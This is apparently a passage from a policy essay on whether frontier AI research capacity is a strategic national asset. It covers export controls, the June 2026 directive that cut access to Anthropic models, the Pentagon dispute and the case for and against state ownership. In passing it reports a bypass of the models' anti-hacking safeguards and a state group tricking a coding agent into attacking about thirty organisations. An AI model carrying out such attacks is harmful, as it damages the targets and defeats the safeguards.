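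Some of Kaplan's evidence concerns reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives feedback. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability, so the improvement came after pretraining. But reinforcement learning also uses chips, so the improvement could have come from better methods, more computing or both. Anthropic has not published which new algorithms it used or how much each one helped.

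The figures also cover only single training runs, and a laboratory does far more computing than that. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. One such run would be about 1.4 per cent of the quarter's spending. Much of the rest pays for serving customers, running experiments and producing training data.

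Kaplan thinks compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his article. He also thinks that a developer that placed no limits on its own research could stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ operations. Both can be true if the developer uses its chips to find better methods and then needs fewer chips for the final training run.

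Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this kind of research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A rival with as much research labour as the leader, counting both people and AI, but a tenth of the compute would progress about 35 per cent as fast (0.1^0.45). To keep up, it would need 6.6 times as much research labour, and any AI researchers it added would need chips too. Tadepalli concludes that limits on research compute would be effective. But the formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates for AI companies ranged from about zero to 2.58. The lower the elasticity, the more chip controls would slow a rival.

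Chips also affect how useful a stolen method is. In experiments reported in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, improved results as much as using 6 times more compute in training runs of about 10¹⁵ operations, and 28 times more at 10¹⁷. By extrapolation, the gain was equivalent to 91 times more compute at the scale of the original Transformer in 2017. A rival with few chips would therefore have gained much less from the idea. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that many innovations help more at larger scales, but doubts that this would do much to slow an intelligence explosion.

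Faster progress in methods does shorten the delay that chip controls cause. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every h months, a rival with 1/k of the leader's compute can reach that level

h × log₂ k months later.

Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 27 months behind. If the halving took four months, the delay would be about 13 months. This calculation assumes that the rival learns the leader's methods as soon as the leader does, so it should understate the delay. Yet the best Chinese models are only about three months behind on general tests. Either their developers are not very short of chips for individual training runs, or they make up for the shortage in other ways, such as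 distillation.

Kaplan's disclosure worried people who hope for an international agreement to slow AI. Some proposed agreements would let everyone share new training methods, because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. The first post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an online discussion of the disclosure, calls it "really bad news" for such plans because a smaller cluster is easier to hide. Vladimir Nesov replies in a comment that "most" Claude models need not include the strongest. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and methods have since become three times as efficient, copying it would still take 10²⁶ operations.

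Chip controls can therefore still slow a rival's research, mainly by limiting how many experiments it can run. They are less useful for keeping the rival below a particular level of ability for long.

### Weights, data and methods

The Biden administration issued the first export controls on model weights in January 2025, in its last days. The rule required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also sorted countries into three tiers for access to chips and weights: eighteen close allies had preferential access, countries under arms embargoes had almost no access, and the rest faced caps on imported computing power.

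The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. It has neither enforced nor replaced the rule since. Enforcement would probably have achieved less than the rule's designers hoped, because the threshold would have excluded most of the Claude models released in 2026 and the rule did not apply to open weights.

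A company can still protect its own model weights, which are files, by encrypting them, limiting who may copy them and watching for unusually large transfers. But if someone steals them even once, these measures have failed and the company cannot make the weights secret again.

Governments have paid less attention to training data. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) reports that American firms are selling specialised data to Chinese laboratories. Companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor work with developers to build data that nobody can collect from the internet. Dagher argues that the government could stop the sales under existing law. This would be easier than policing the internet, because the sellers are a few large companies with contracts and invoices. But a Chinese laboratory could also hire its own experts, or train on an American model's answers.

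Methods are even harder to contain. American export law can cover technical information as well as goods, but it generally exempts published information. A laboratory can keep a method secret, but others may discover it independently, as happened in cryptography. If Kaplan is right that methods now matter more than compute for progress, the most valuable part of research capacity is one of the hardest to guard.

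### People

A researcher who changes jobs takes years of experience to the new employer, including knowledge of what failed. The American "deemed export" rule addresses part of this problem. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, and the company may need a licence.

Applying the rule to frontier models would be very disruptive because so many AI researchers are foreign. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford University's finding that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. The figure does not show why fewer came, but a country that already attracts fewer researchers takes a risk when it tells foreign staff that they may not use their employer's best model, as the US government briefly did in June 2026.

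### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company could be sure of complying only by switching both models off for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

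The trigger was that researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the safeguards meant to stop people from using the models for hacking. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary about it, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Anthropic replied that the method worked only in narrow cases and had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It also said that no developer could release a new model if the government demanded perfect safeguards. Nobody outside has published a test that would settle how dangerous the method was.

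| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | An executive order sets up voluntary government review of frontier models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department sends the directive; Anthropic shuts down both models |
| 23 June | A customer sues |
| 26 June | A second letter exempts Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners, for Mythos 5 only |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the directive |

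The second letter allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. It did not mention Fable 5, which had far more customers. Four days later, the department withdrew the directive after reviewing the security concerns, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 with tighter safeguards, and users abroad had it back by 1 July.

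### The legal grounds

The directive was what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that it needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department has often sent such letters to firms that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually concern particular customers, but this one concerned every foreigner in the world.

The Commerce Department cited two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) analyses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the department to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The department's own export regulations also allow it to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including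 China and Russia.

Mayer Brown, a law firm, sees problems with both. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not name an item for which the models were needed. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, so it seems a weak basis for barring people from elsewhere, such as a Canadian accountant. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual reason to worry about foreign spies.

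Treating access as an export was an even larger step. Someone in Toronto who uses Fable 5 sends text to a server and gets text back, while the model stays where it is. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives neither the source code nor controlled technology, and cloud companies had relied on those opinions. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department did not yet have that power.

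Whatever the law says, the department had a practical argument. A spy who can get a model to do the work through an ordinary account does not need its weights. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the detailed work, and a few of the attacks succeeded. Controls on model files alone would not have stopped the group.

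The customer that sued, Legion LegalTech, used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It asked the court to strike down the directive, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its legal powers. The department withdrew the directive a week later, so the court may never have to decide whether access to a model is an export, a question that matters to every company that sells AI over the internet. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality.

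Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Fable 5.2. The government has gained influence by less formal means. On 26 June another developer said it was, at the government's request, releasing its new models first to a small group of partners. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite reports that other leading companies have agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. Developers may prefer such an arrangement to a sudden order, but outsiders can see less of it and have no published rule to challenge.

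### What the directive says about control

The US government cut off access to a frontier model worldwide within hours, without a new law or a court order. A state can therefore withdraw model access faster than any other part of research capacity, at least from customers who use a company's servers.

The case is weaker evidence that states are starting to guard research capacity. The government acted because it feared hacking, and the published accounts do not mention the models' value to science as a reason. It might have sent the same letter about a model that could break into computers but was useless in a laboratory. Politics may also have played a part. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over how the armed forces could use its models, and some observers suspected retaliation. Rasser says his criticism holds even if there was no retaliation,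 because the government had no trusted process for checking a company's claim about a competitor's model.

The directive offers some support for premise 3. The government was worried about one military use, hacking, but the order took the models away from lawyers, programmers and scientists too. It also barred foreign researchers at Anthropic from using the company's best tools for two weeks. Fable 5 uses the same weights for hacking as for legal work, programming and science, and only its safeguards separated hacking from the rest. Once the government stopped trusting those safeguards, it could not restrict hacking alone. The exemptions of 26 June went only to people the government trusted, who could then use Mythos 5 for any purpose.

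The order also did not slow research in China. Chinese developers kept their chips, methods and staff, and on 16 July Moonshot announced its open model Kimi K3. Foreign customers lost a supplier for 18 days, which may have encouraged some to look for another.

Overall, the record on premise 5 is mixed. A state can limit a rival's access to chips and particular models, and it can help companies protect their weights. It has much less control over methods and people, so it can probably delay a capable rival by months or a few years but not keep it out of the field.

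### China's measures

China's government has acted more directly to keep people and companies from leaving. In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, a developer of AI agents that Chinese engineers had founded and later moved to Singapore. China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese laws on export controls and technology transfer. The companies had to unwind the purchase.

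The Manus case fits the argument about research capacity better than the American directive does. Manus had no dangerous security flaw to contain. China stood to lose a skilled team and its technology, and it claimed authority over both even after the company moved abroad. However, Manus was known for a commercial product, not for research with obvious military uses, so the government may simply have wanted to keep a successful business.

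The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information or that the United States might detain them. This was advice, not a formal ban, but researchers whose employers depend on the government's goodwill may feel they have to follow it. Limiting travel also means that researchers learn less from foreign colleagues.

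China has so far let its developers publish the weights of their best models, which gives every rival access to those models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, thinks China is unlikely to keep allowing this for the most powerful ones. The government might change its mind if, for example, someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese targets. A ban would affect only new models, since nobody can recall weights that have already been downloaded.

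### Countries that depend on foreign models

Most countries have no frontier developer to control. All fifty top-ranked foundation models come from the United States or China, according to an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Other countries mostly use these models over the internet. When Anthropic shut down Fable 5, businesses and government users in allied countries lost it without warning. Their contracts usually gave them no remedy, because the company was obeying the law. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody else might switch off overnight.

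Losing access can make such a country's companies less productive than competitors that still have the model, and can deprive its security teams of a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. Attackers may still use open models or false accounts, so a control meant to prevent hacking can leave an ally less protected.

Few countries can afford to build a national model that competes with the leading ones. The cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws as much power as a small city. The European Union plans four or five data centres of about that size, while a single American data centre, Colossus 2, already has about 550,000 chips.

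Spending heavily on AI does not make a state independent either. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024 and has an agreement for an enormous data-centre campus. In return it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects in the same index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Most of these projects began before June 2026, so they show how widespread worry about dependence already was, but give little evidence of how much the shutdown added to it.

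As a cheaper option, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend running open models on a country's own computers for government and critical infrastructure, at a cost of tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. The system would be some months behind the frontier, but no foreign government could turn it off. They think it would be enough for much routine security work, such as sorting alerts and deciding which flaws to repair first. It would be less adequate against an attacker with a frontier model. In the British and American tests of July 2026, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.

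Even this plan depends partly on the two leading states. The best open models are Chinese, and in July the White House was considering whether to ban American businesses from using them. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies signed a statement defending open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign, and were reportedly urging the government to take the opposite course. If the United States banned Chinese models and pressed its allies to do the same, those allies could also lose their alternative to American models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to keep their own copies of lawfully obtained weights and enough chips to run them.

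Satellite navigation suggests how other states may respond in the long run. After the United States stopped degrading civilian GPS, it could still deny the signal in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived its own system, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. But a country that wanted an AI equivalent of Galileo would have to keep paying to rebuild it, because a frontier model is out of date within months, while a navigation system can remain useful for decades.

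## Whether research capacity is a strategic asset, and what state action that supports

The argument's conclusion requires research capacity to be strategic in a narrow sense, meaning that firms and armed forces will mishandle it unless the state steps in. Officials often use the word more loosely, for any technology they consider important. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) defines the narrow sense and explains how to test for it.

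### What makes an asset strategic

Their formula has three factors:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is the asset's usefulness to the economy or the armed forces. An externality is an effect on others that decision-makers have little reason to consider. For example, a company spends too little on basic research because other companies get much of the benefit. Nationalisation is the degree to which the externality helps or harms one country and not its rivals. The term does not refer to state ownership here.

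Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. American infantry platoons rely on M240 machine guns, but most countries can easily make or buy them. A new brewing technique might be hard for competitors to copy, but beer has little effect on national power. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, is important and too expensive for any company to build, but the 35 nations behind it will share the gains. One very low score can also outweigh two high ones. An asset with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 comes to about 0.08, while an asset that scores 0.5 on all three comes to 0.125. Even nuclear weapons can score low in this sense, if the state already gives them all the attention they need.

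Ding and Dafoe describe three forms of externality, which they call logics.

The cumulative logic applies where scale, experience or an early start makes it hard for newcomers to enter. China's aircraft engine makers, for example, still trail the leaders despite government support.

The infrastructure logic applies where the benefits spread across a whole economy or military, so that no single firm or armed service has enough reason to pay for them. For example, Germany had better radar than Britain in the 1930s, but its navy shared nothing about it with the air force. German radar detected a British bomber attack two days after Britain declared war, but no fighters took off to meet it.

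The argument about dependency applies when an essential good has few suppliers and few substitutes. In 1988 Avtex, an American clothing-fibre company, announced that it was closing because of foreign competition. It turned out to be the only producer of a rayon fibre required for American missiles and rockets, and approving a replacement would have taken longer than the existing stock would last.

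### How well AI research capacity fits

Research capacity is clearly important for cryptography, software and mathematics, and less so for missiles and ships, where testing and production take most of the time. Research also has externalities, so companies do too little of it and probably spend too little on security. If a spy steals a model, its developer loses some sales, but the country may lose a military advantage.

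The case for treating research capacity as a strategic asset is weakest on nationalisation. Ding and Dafoe give publications in basic science a score of zero on this factor, because every country can read them. The same reasoning applies to published training methods and to model weights that anyone can download. Unpublished findings, skilled teams and advanced chips score higher.

The cumulative logic only partly fits AI research. A frontier developer needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, and its models now help to improve their successors, so the barriers to entry are high. But private investors have not held back, contrary to what the theory suggests. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Chinese developers have also entered despite the barriers. The logic would fit much better if AI research became strongly self-reinforcing,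 as it does in most of Sytsma's runs where the leader pulls away.

Ding and Dafoe consider the infrastructure logic the most important for AI. They were writing about AI as a general-purpose technology, but research capacity that can serve batteries, drugs and armour fits that description at least as well. The difficulty is again that the benefits cross borders. A published training method works equally well in Beijing, unlike a railway in Ohio, which mostly helped American farms and factories.

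The dependency logic fits chips, which come largely from factories in Taiwan, and countries that rent foreign models, as the shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed. It fits the United States' own use of models less well, because several American companies sell similar ones. Ding and Dafoe also exclude technologies that a state does not have to keep buying. Downloaded model weights fall into this category, although they go out of date within months.

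Research capacity is therefore strategic mainly as infrastructure, and some of its parts are much more strategic than others.

### Why a strategic asset need not belong to the state

Under this theory, the right remedy depends on what firms or armed forces are getting wrong. The American government worked out a deal with the aerospace industry to keep Avtex open, rather than buying the company. The German state already owned its radar, but the navy and the air force needed a way to share information.

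Remedies can also work against each other. When Ding and Dafoe wrote, American firms had about half of the world market for chipmaking equipment. Refusing to sell to China exploits its dependence on that equipment, but it may also shift sales to European and Japanese competitors, which weakens the American firms' cumulative advantage.

Applying the label "strategic" too broadly also does harm. In 1986 the United States declared the whole machine-tool industry strategic, although many machine tools were standard products that several countries made, and persuaded Japan and other countries to limit their exports. The limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, which had been reducing American dependence on Japan. A narrower policy would have concentrated on tools such as grinders for ceramics, where Japan dominated American imports. A government that declared all AI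 research capacity strategic would risk the same mistake.

The theory advises governments and does not predict what they will do, so a state could neglect an asset that meets every test or seize one that meets none. Ding and Dafoe also say that their history illustrates the theory but cannot prove that states which follow it become richer or stronger. People who accept the "strategic asset" label also draw different conclusions from it. Richards and Arrington (2026) write in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* that governments and others now view advanced AI as a strategic national asset, then argue for independent oversight.

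### From funding to ownership

The table lists seven actions a state might take, from mildest to most drastic, and what has to be true for each to make sense.

| Response | What it requires | Current American case |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Premise 1, and too little private research | Genesis Mission awards to outside teams |
| Procurement | A product that the armed forces can use | The Pentagon's purchases of AI models |
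| State research programme | Premise 1, and premise 3 if it serves both ends | The Genesis Mission's laboratories and supercomputers |
| Voluntary testing | Some dangerous models, and a lead long enough for defenders to use | The executive order of 2 June 2026 |
| Licensing | Premises 4 and 5 | Export licences for chips |
| Ban on some research | Premise 1 for AI research by AI, and premise 5 | The Sanders and Casar bill |
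| Ownership | All five premises, and no milder measure that would do | None for a frontier developer |

State funding of research can pay off even if rivals learn the results, because the country still gets the new drug or battery. State ownership is the only response that requires the full argument that research capacity is a strategic asset. The closest current equivalent is the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which the government owns and contractors mostly run.

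### The Genesis Mission after a year

The Genesis Mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. That would require growth of about 7 per cent a year, though there is no agreed way to measure scientific productivity. By October 2026 the programme had chosen 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). It had received more than 5,000 proposals, so fewer than 6 per cent succeeded. EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* reports that Nvidia has promised the programme computing and expertise, so even the state's own effort relies on private industry.

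The Genesis Mission's funding is small compared with private spending. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reports $159 million in new second-phase awards, about 1.6 per cent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter. Some of the money may also have been diverted from other research, though Darío Gil, who leads the programme, disputed reports that his office was doing this, according to Zhang.

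The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) describes projects in energy, basic science and national security. A government that believed premise 3 might well build such a programme. But the department was responsible for both civilian energy and nuclear weapons long before it had AI agents, so the mix of projects is weak evidence that AI is bringing civilian and military work together.

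### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government that buys access to an AI model does not always control how it can use it. The US armed forces began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later refused to authorise its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, while the government said it could accept no restrictions. On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth determined that buying from Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. It also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department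 of War*.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

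The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law was written with hostile states in mind and covered suppliers that might sabotage a product or steal data, not a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October the company asked all the court's judges to reconsider. The case was still open in November.

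The dispute is about how the armed forces may use an existing model, and neither side's case depends on whether AI speeds up research. A government that saw Anthropic's research capacity as a strategic asset would have reason to keep working with the company, but the Pentagon pushed it out and treated Claude as a product with substitutes. By September, according to its chief technology officer, the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers.

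A presidential memo in June went further towards government control. Constantin reports that it bars suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves. That gives the government one of the main benefits of ownership while the supplier stays privately owned.

### When voluntary testing becomes a licence

The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, promises not to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation". It tells agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory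 licensing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

The test measures hacking, so a model could transform chemistry without reaching the threshold. The order is therefore better evidence that the government worries about cyberattacks than that it wants to guard research capacity.

It is also hard to tell how voluntary the system is. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finished the framework in August but had not published it in September. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, and points out that outsiders do not know which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Companies may formally be free to refuse, but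 they will remember that ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for Anthropic's best models.

In late September, President Trump and six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Such agreements let a government influence research without taking responsibility for running it. They also leave companies and the public with few rules they could challenge in court.

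### Bans on some research

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter law in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The law would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke it could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their right to exist. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare the prison term with the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

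The bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human mental abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. An AI system that could do a researcher's whole job in many fields would probably meet that definition. The ban would therefore give up most of the economic and military gain that the five premises describe. Its sponsors think superintelligence is too dangerous for anyone to build, so they would support the ban even if all five premises were true. But they need other countries to stop too, and the bill calls for international agreements and export controls.

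Casar has since favoured something narrower. In November he called a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, according to the magazine Reason. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna also plans a bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. Such laws would still allow AI to work on batteries and drugs. By targeting the feedback loop that makes premise 4 most plausible, they could prevent a runaway lead as well as a loss of control.

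It is hard to decide how much automation a law should ban. If it banned level 5 on Epoch AI's scale, at which AI does a whole task almost alone, companies could keep a person in charge of each task and still get much of the speed-up. A ban at level 3 would cover work that companies do every day, and inspectors would need access to the companies' internal records to enforce it. If only one country enforced either ban, it would also slow its own research while its rivals continued.

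### The case for a takeover

If premise 3 is true, the company with the best research AI controls the state's future weapons research, whether it wants to or not. An ordinary arms manufacturer controls a few weapons, but this company could control the means of inventing most of the next generation. Its directors answer to shareholders, and it could refuse military work, unknowingly sell access to its AI to a rival state's engineers, or go bankrupt. In April the appeals court wrote of "a single private company" facing a contained financial loss while the armed forces needed AI for a war. Supporters of a takeover can reply that no state should let its defence depend on such a company's consent.

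The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, makes a milder version of this point. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects when a vendor that armed forces depend on "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it. State ownership would remove the problem, because the people who set the model's limits would work for the state.

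Secrecy is another reason for a state to run its own laboratory. A private developer hires from all over the world and sells answers to millions of customers, some of whom use them to train competing models. A state laboratory could vet its staff, cut its networks off from the internet and sell nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their cryptographic methods secret, apparently by their own choice, but another company might have published such methods.

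A single command could also stop companies from repeating each other's work. Suppose five equal companies each do the same secret research. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, one laboratory with all their staff and chips would progress five times as fast as each does now. Five is an upper limit, because real companies do not do identical work and large organisations also waste effort. But even doubling the speed would greatly help a country in a close race.

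### The case against a takeover

A state that took over the leading companies would have to cover their spending. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, more than a quarter of what the Pentagon planned to spend on all research, development and testing in 2025. Private investors and customers now provide that money. They would stop if the state kept the best models for itself, and investors in other industries might wonder whether the state would take over their companies too.

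A government can take over a company's chips and weights, but it cannot make the company's best scientists stay. Many researchers are foreign, and a state laboratory might be unable to clear them for secret work. Some Americans would object to its purpose. Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's main competitors, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon, according to the Clearinghouse.

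The damage to the wider economy might be larger still. Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that one country overtakes another by spreading a general-purpose technology more widely through its economy, rather than by being first to dominate new industries, as the more familiar explanation holds. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power after spreading machine tools and the skills to use them across many industries. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, which used computers more widely. Ding gives much of the credit for this wider adoption to the broad training of ordinary engineers.

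If Ding is right, a state that restricts access to its best AI to protect a research lead may lose the larger contest for power. His evidence comes from technologies that could not do research themselves, so a runaway lead in AI might not follow the same pattern. A state could also take over a laboratory and still sell its models, but selling them more widely would reduce the secrecy it gained.

State-run technology can fall behind even in the armed forces. In the 1980s the Pentagon used about 400 programming languages and variants and tried to replace them with its own standard language, Ada. Ding and Dafoe describe how this cut military programmers off from commercial software, which was improving much faster. One defence official later said that almost any existing language would have been a better choice.

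A takeover would also concentrate power. In the Pentagon dispute, a private company could refuse to help with mass surveillance, and a court could decide whether the government had punished it illegally. If the state owned the laboratory, the same officials would decide how to use the AI and carry out those decisions, and few outsiders would know. Company ownership also concentrates power, but competitors, courts and the government can limit what a company does with it.

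Finally, the state may already have the tools it needs. Contracts can reserve computing for military projects, and licences can cover chips and a few dangerous findings. The June memo stops suppliers from changing models that troops rely on. After a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon moved most of its classified AI work elsewhere in about six months. Such measures can also be abused. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the September ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

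The argument from contracts is strong only while several companies have similar models. If one company's lead kept growing, the Pentagon could not replace that company, which could then dictate its terms. Much of the disagreement about a takeover is therefore about premise 4.

### Whether fusion strengthens both sides

Fusion makes control more attractive, because the same models that design batteries could design weapons. It also makes control more expensive, because a state cannot lock up the weapons research without locking up the batteries. A simple calculation shows how the two effects combine:

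net gain from control = φ × (g × M − h × E)

Here φ is the share of research capacity that serves both military and economic purposes. M is the military value of controlling all of it, and E is its economic value. A measure secures a share g of the military value and destroys a share h of the economic value. The calculation assumes that the state can isolate purely military research without harming the economy.

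As an invented example, suppose the economic value of research capacity (E) is 100 and its military value (M) is 20. State ownership secures all of the military value but destroys 40 per cent of the economic value. Guarding model weights and a few secret findings secures half of the military value and destroys 5 per cent of the economic value.

| Measure | Net gain if a fifth of capacity serves both ends | Net gain if all of it does |
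|---|---|---|
| Ownership | −4 | −20 |
| Guarding weights and a few findings | +1 | +5 |

More fusion increases both the benefit of a good choice and the harm of a bad one, but it does not change which choice is good. That depends on how much damage a measure does relative to the security it provides. Someone who believes premise 3 therefore has a reason to choose the form of control carefully, but not yet a reason to prefer the strictest one.

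With these numbers, ownership does better than taking no action once M is above 40, and better than guarding once M is above 70. A war could raise M that far, and so could a company whose lead was growing too fast for anyone to catch up. Officials may also act as if M were high when it is not, because a stolen weapon design would cause a scandal, while nobody would notice industries that failed to develop.
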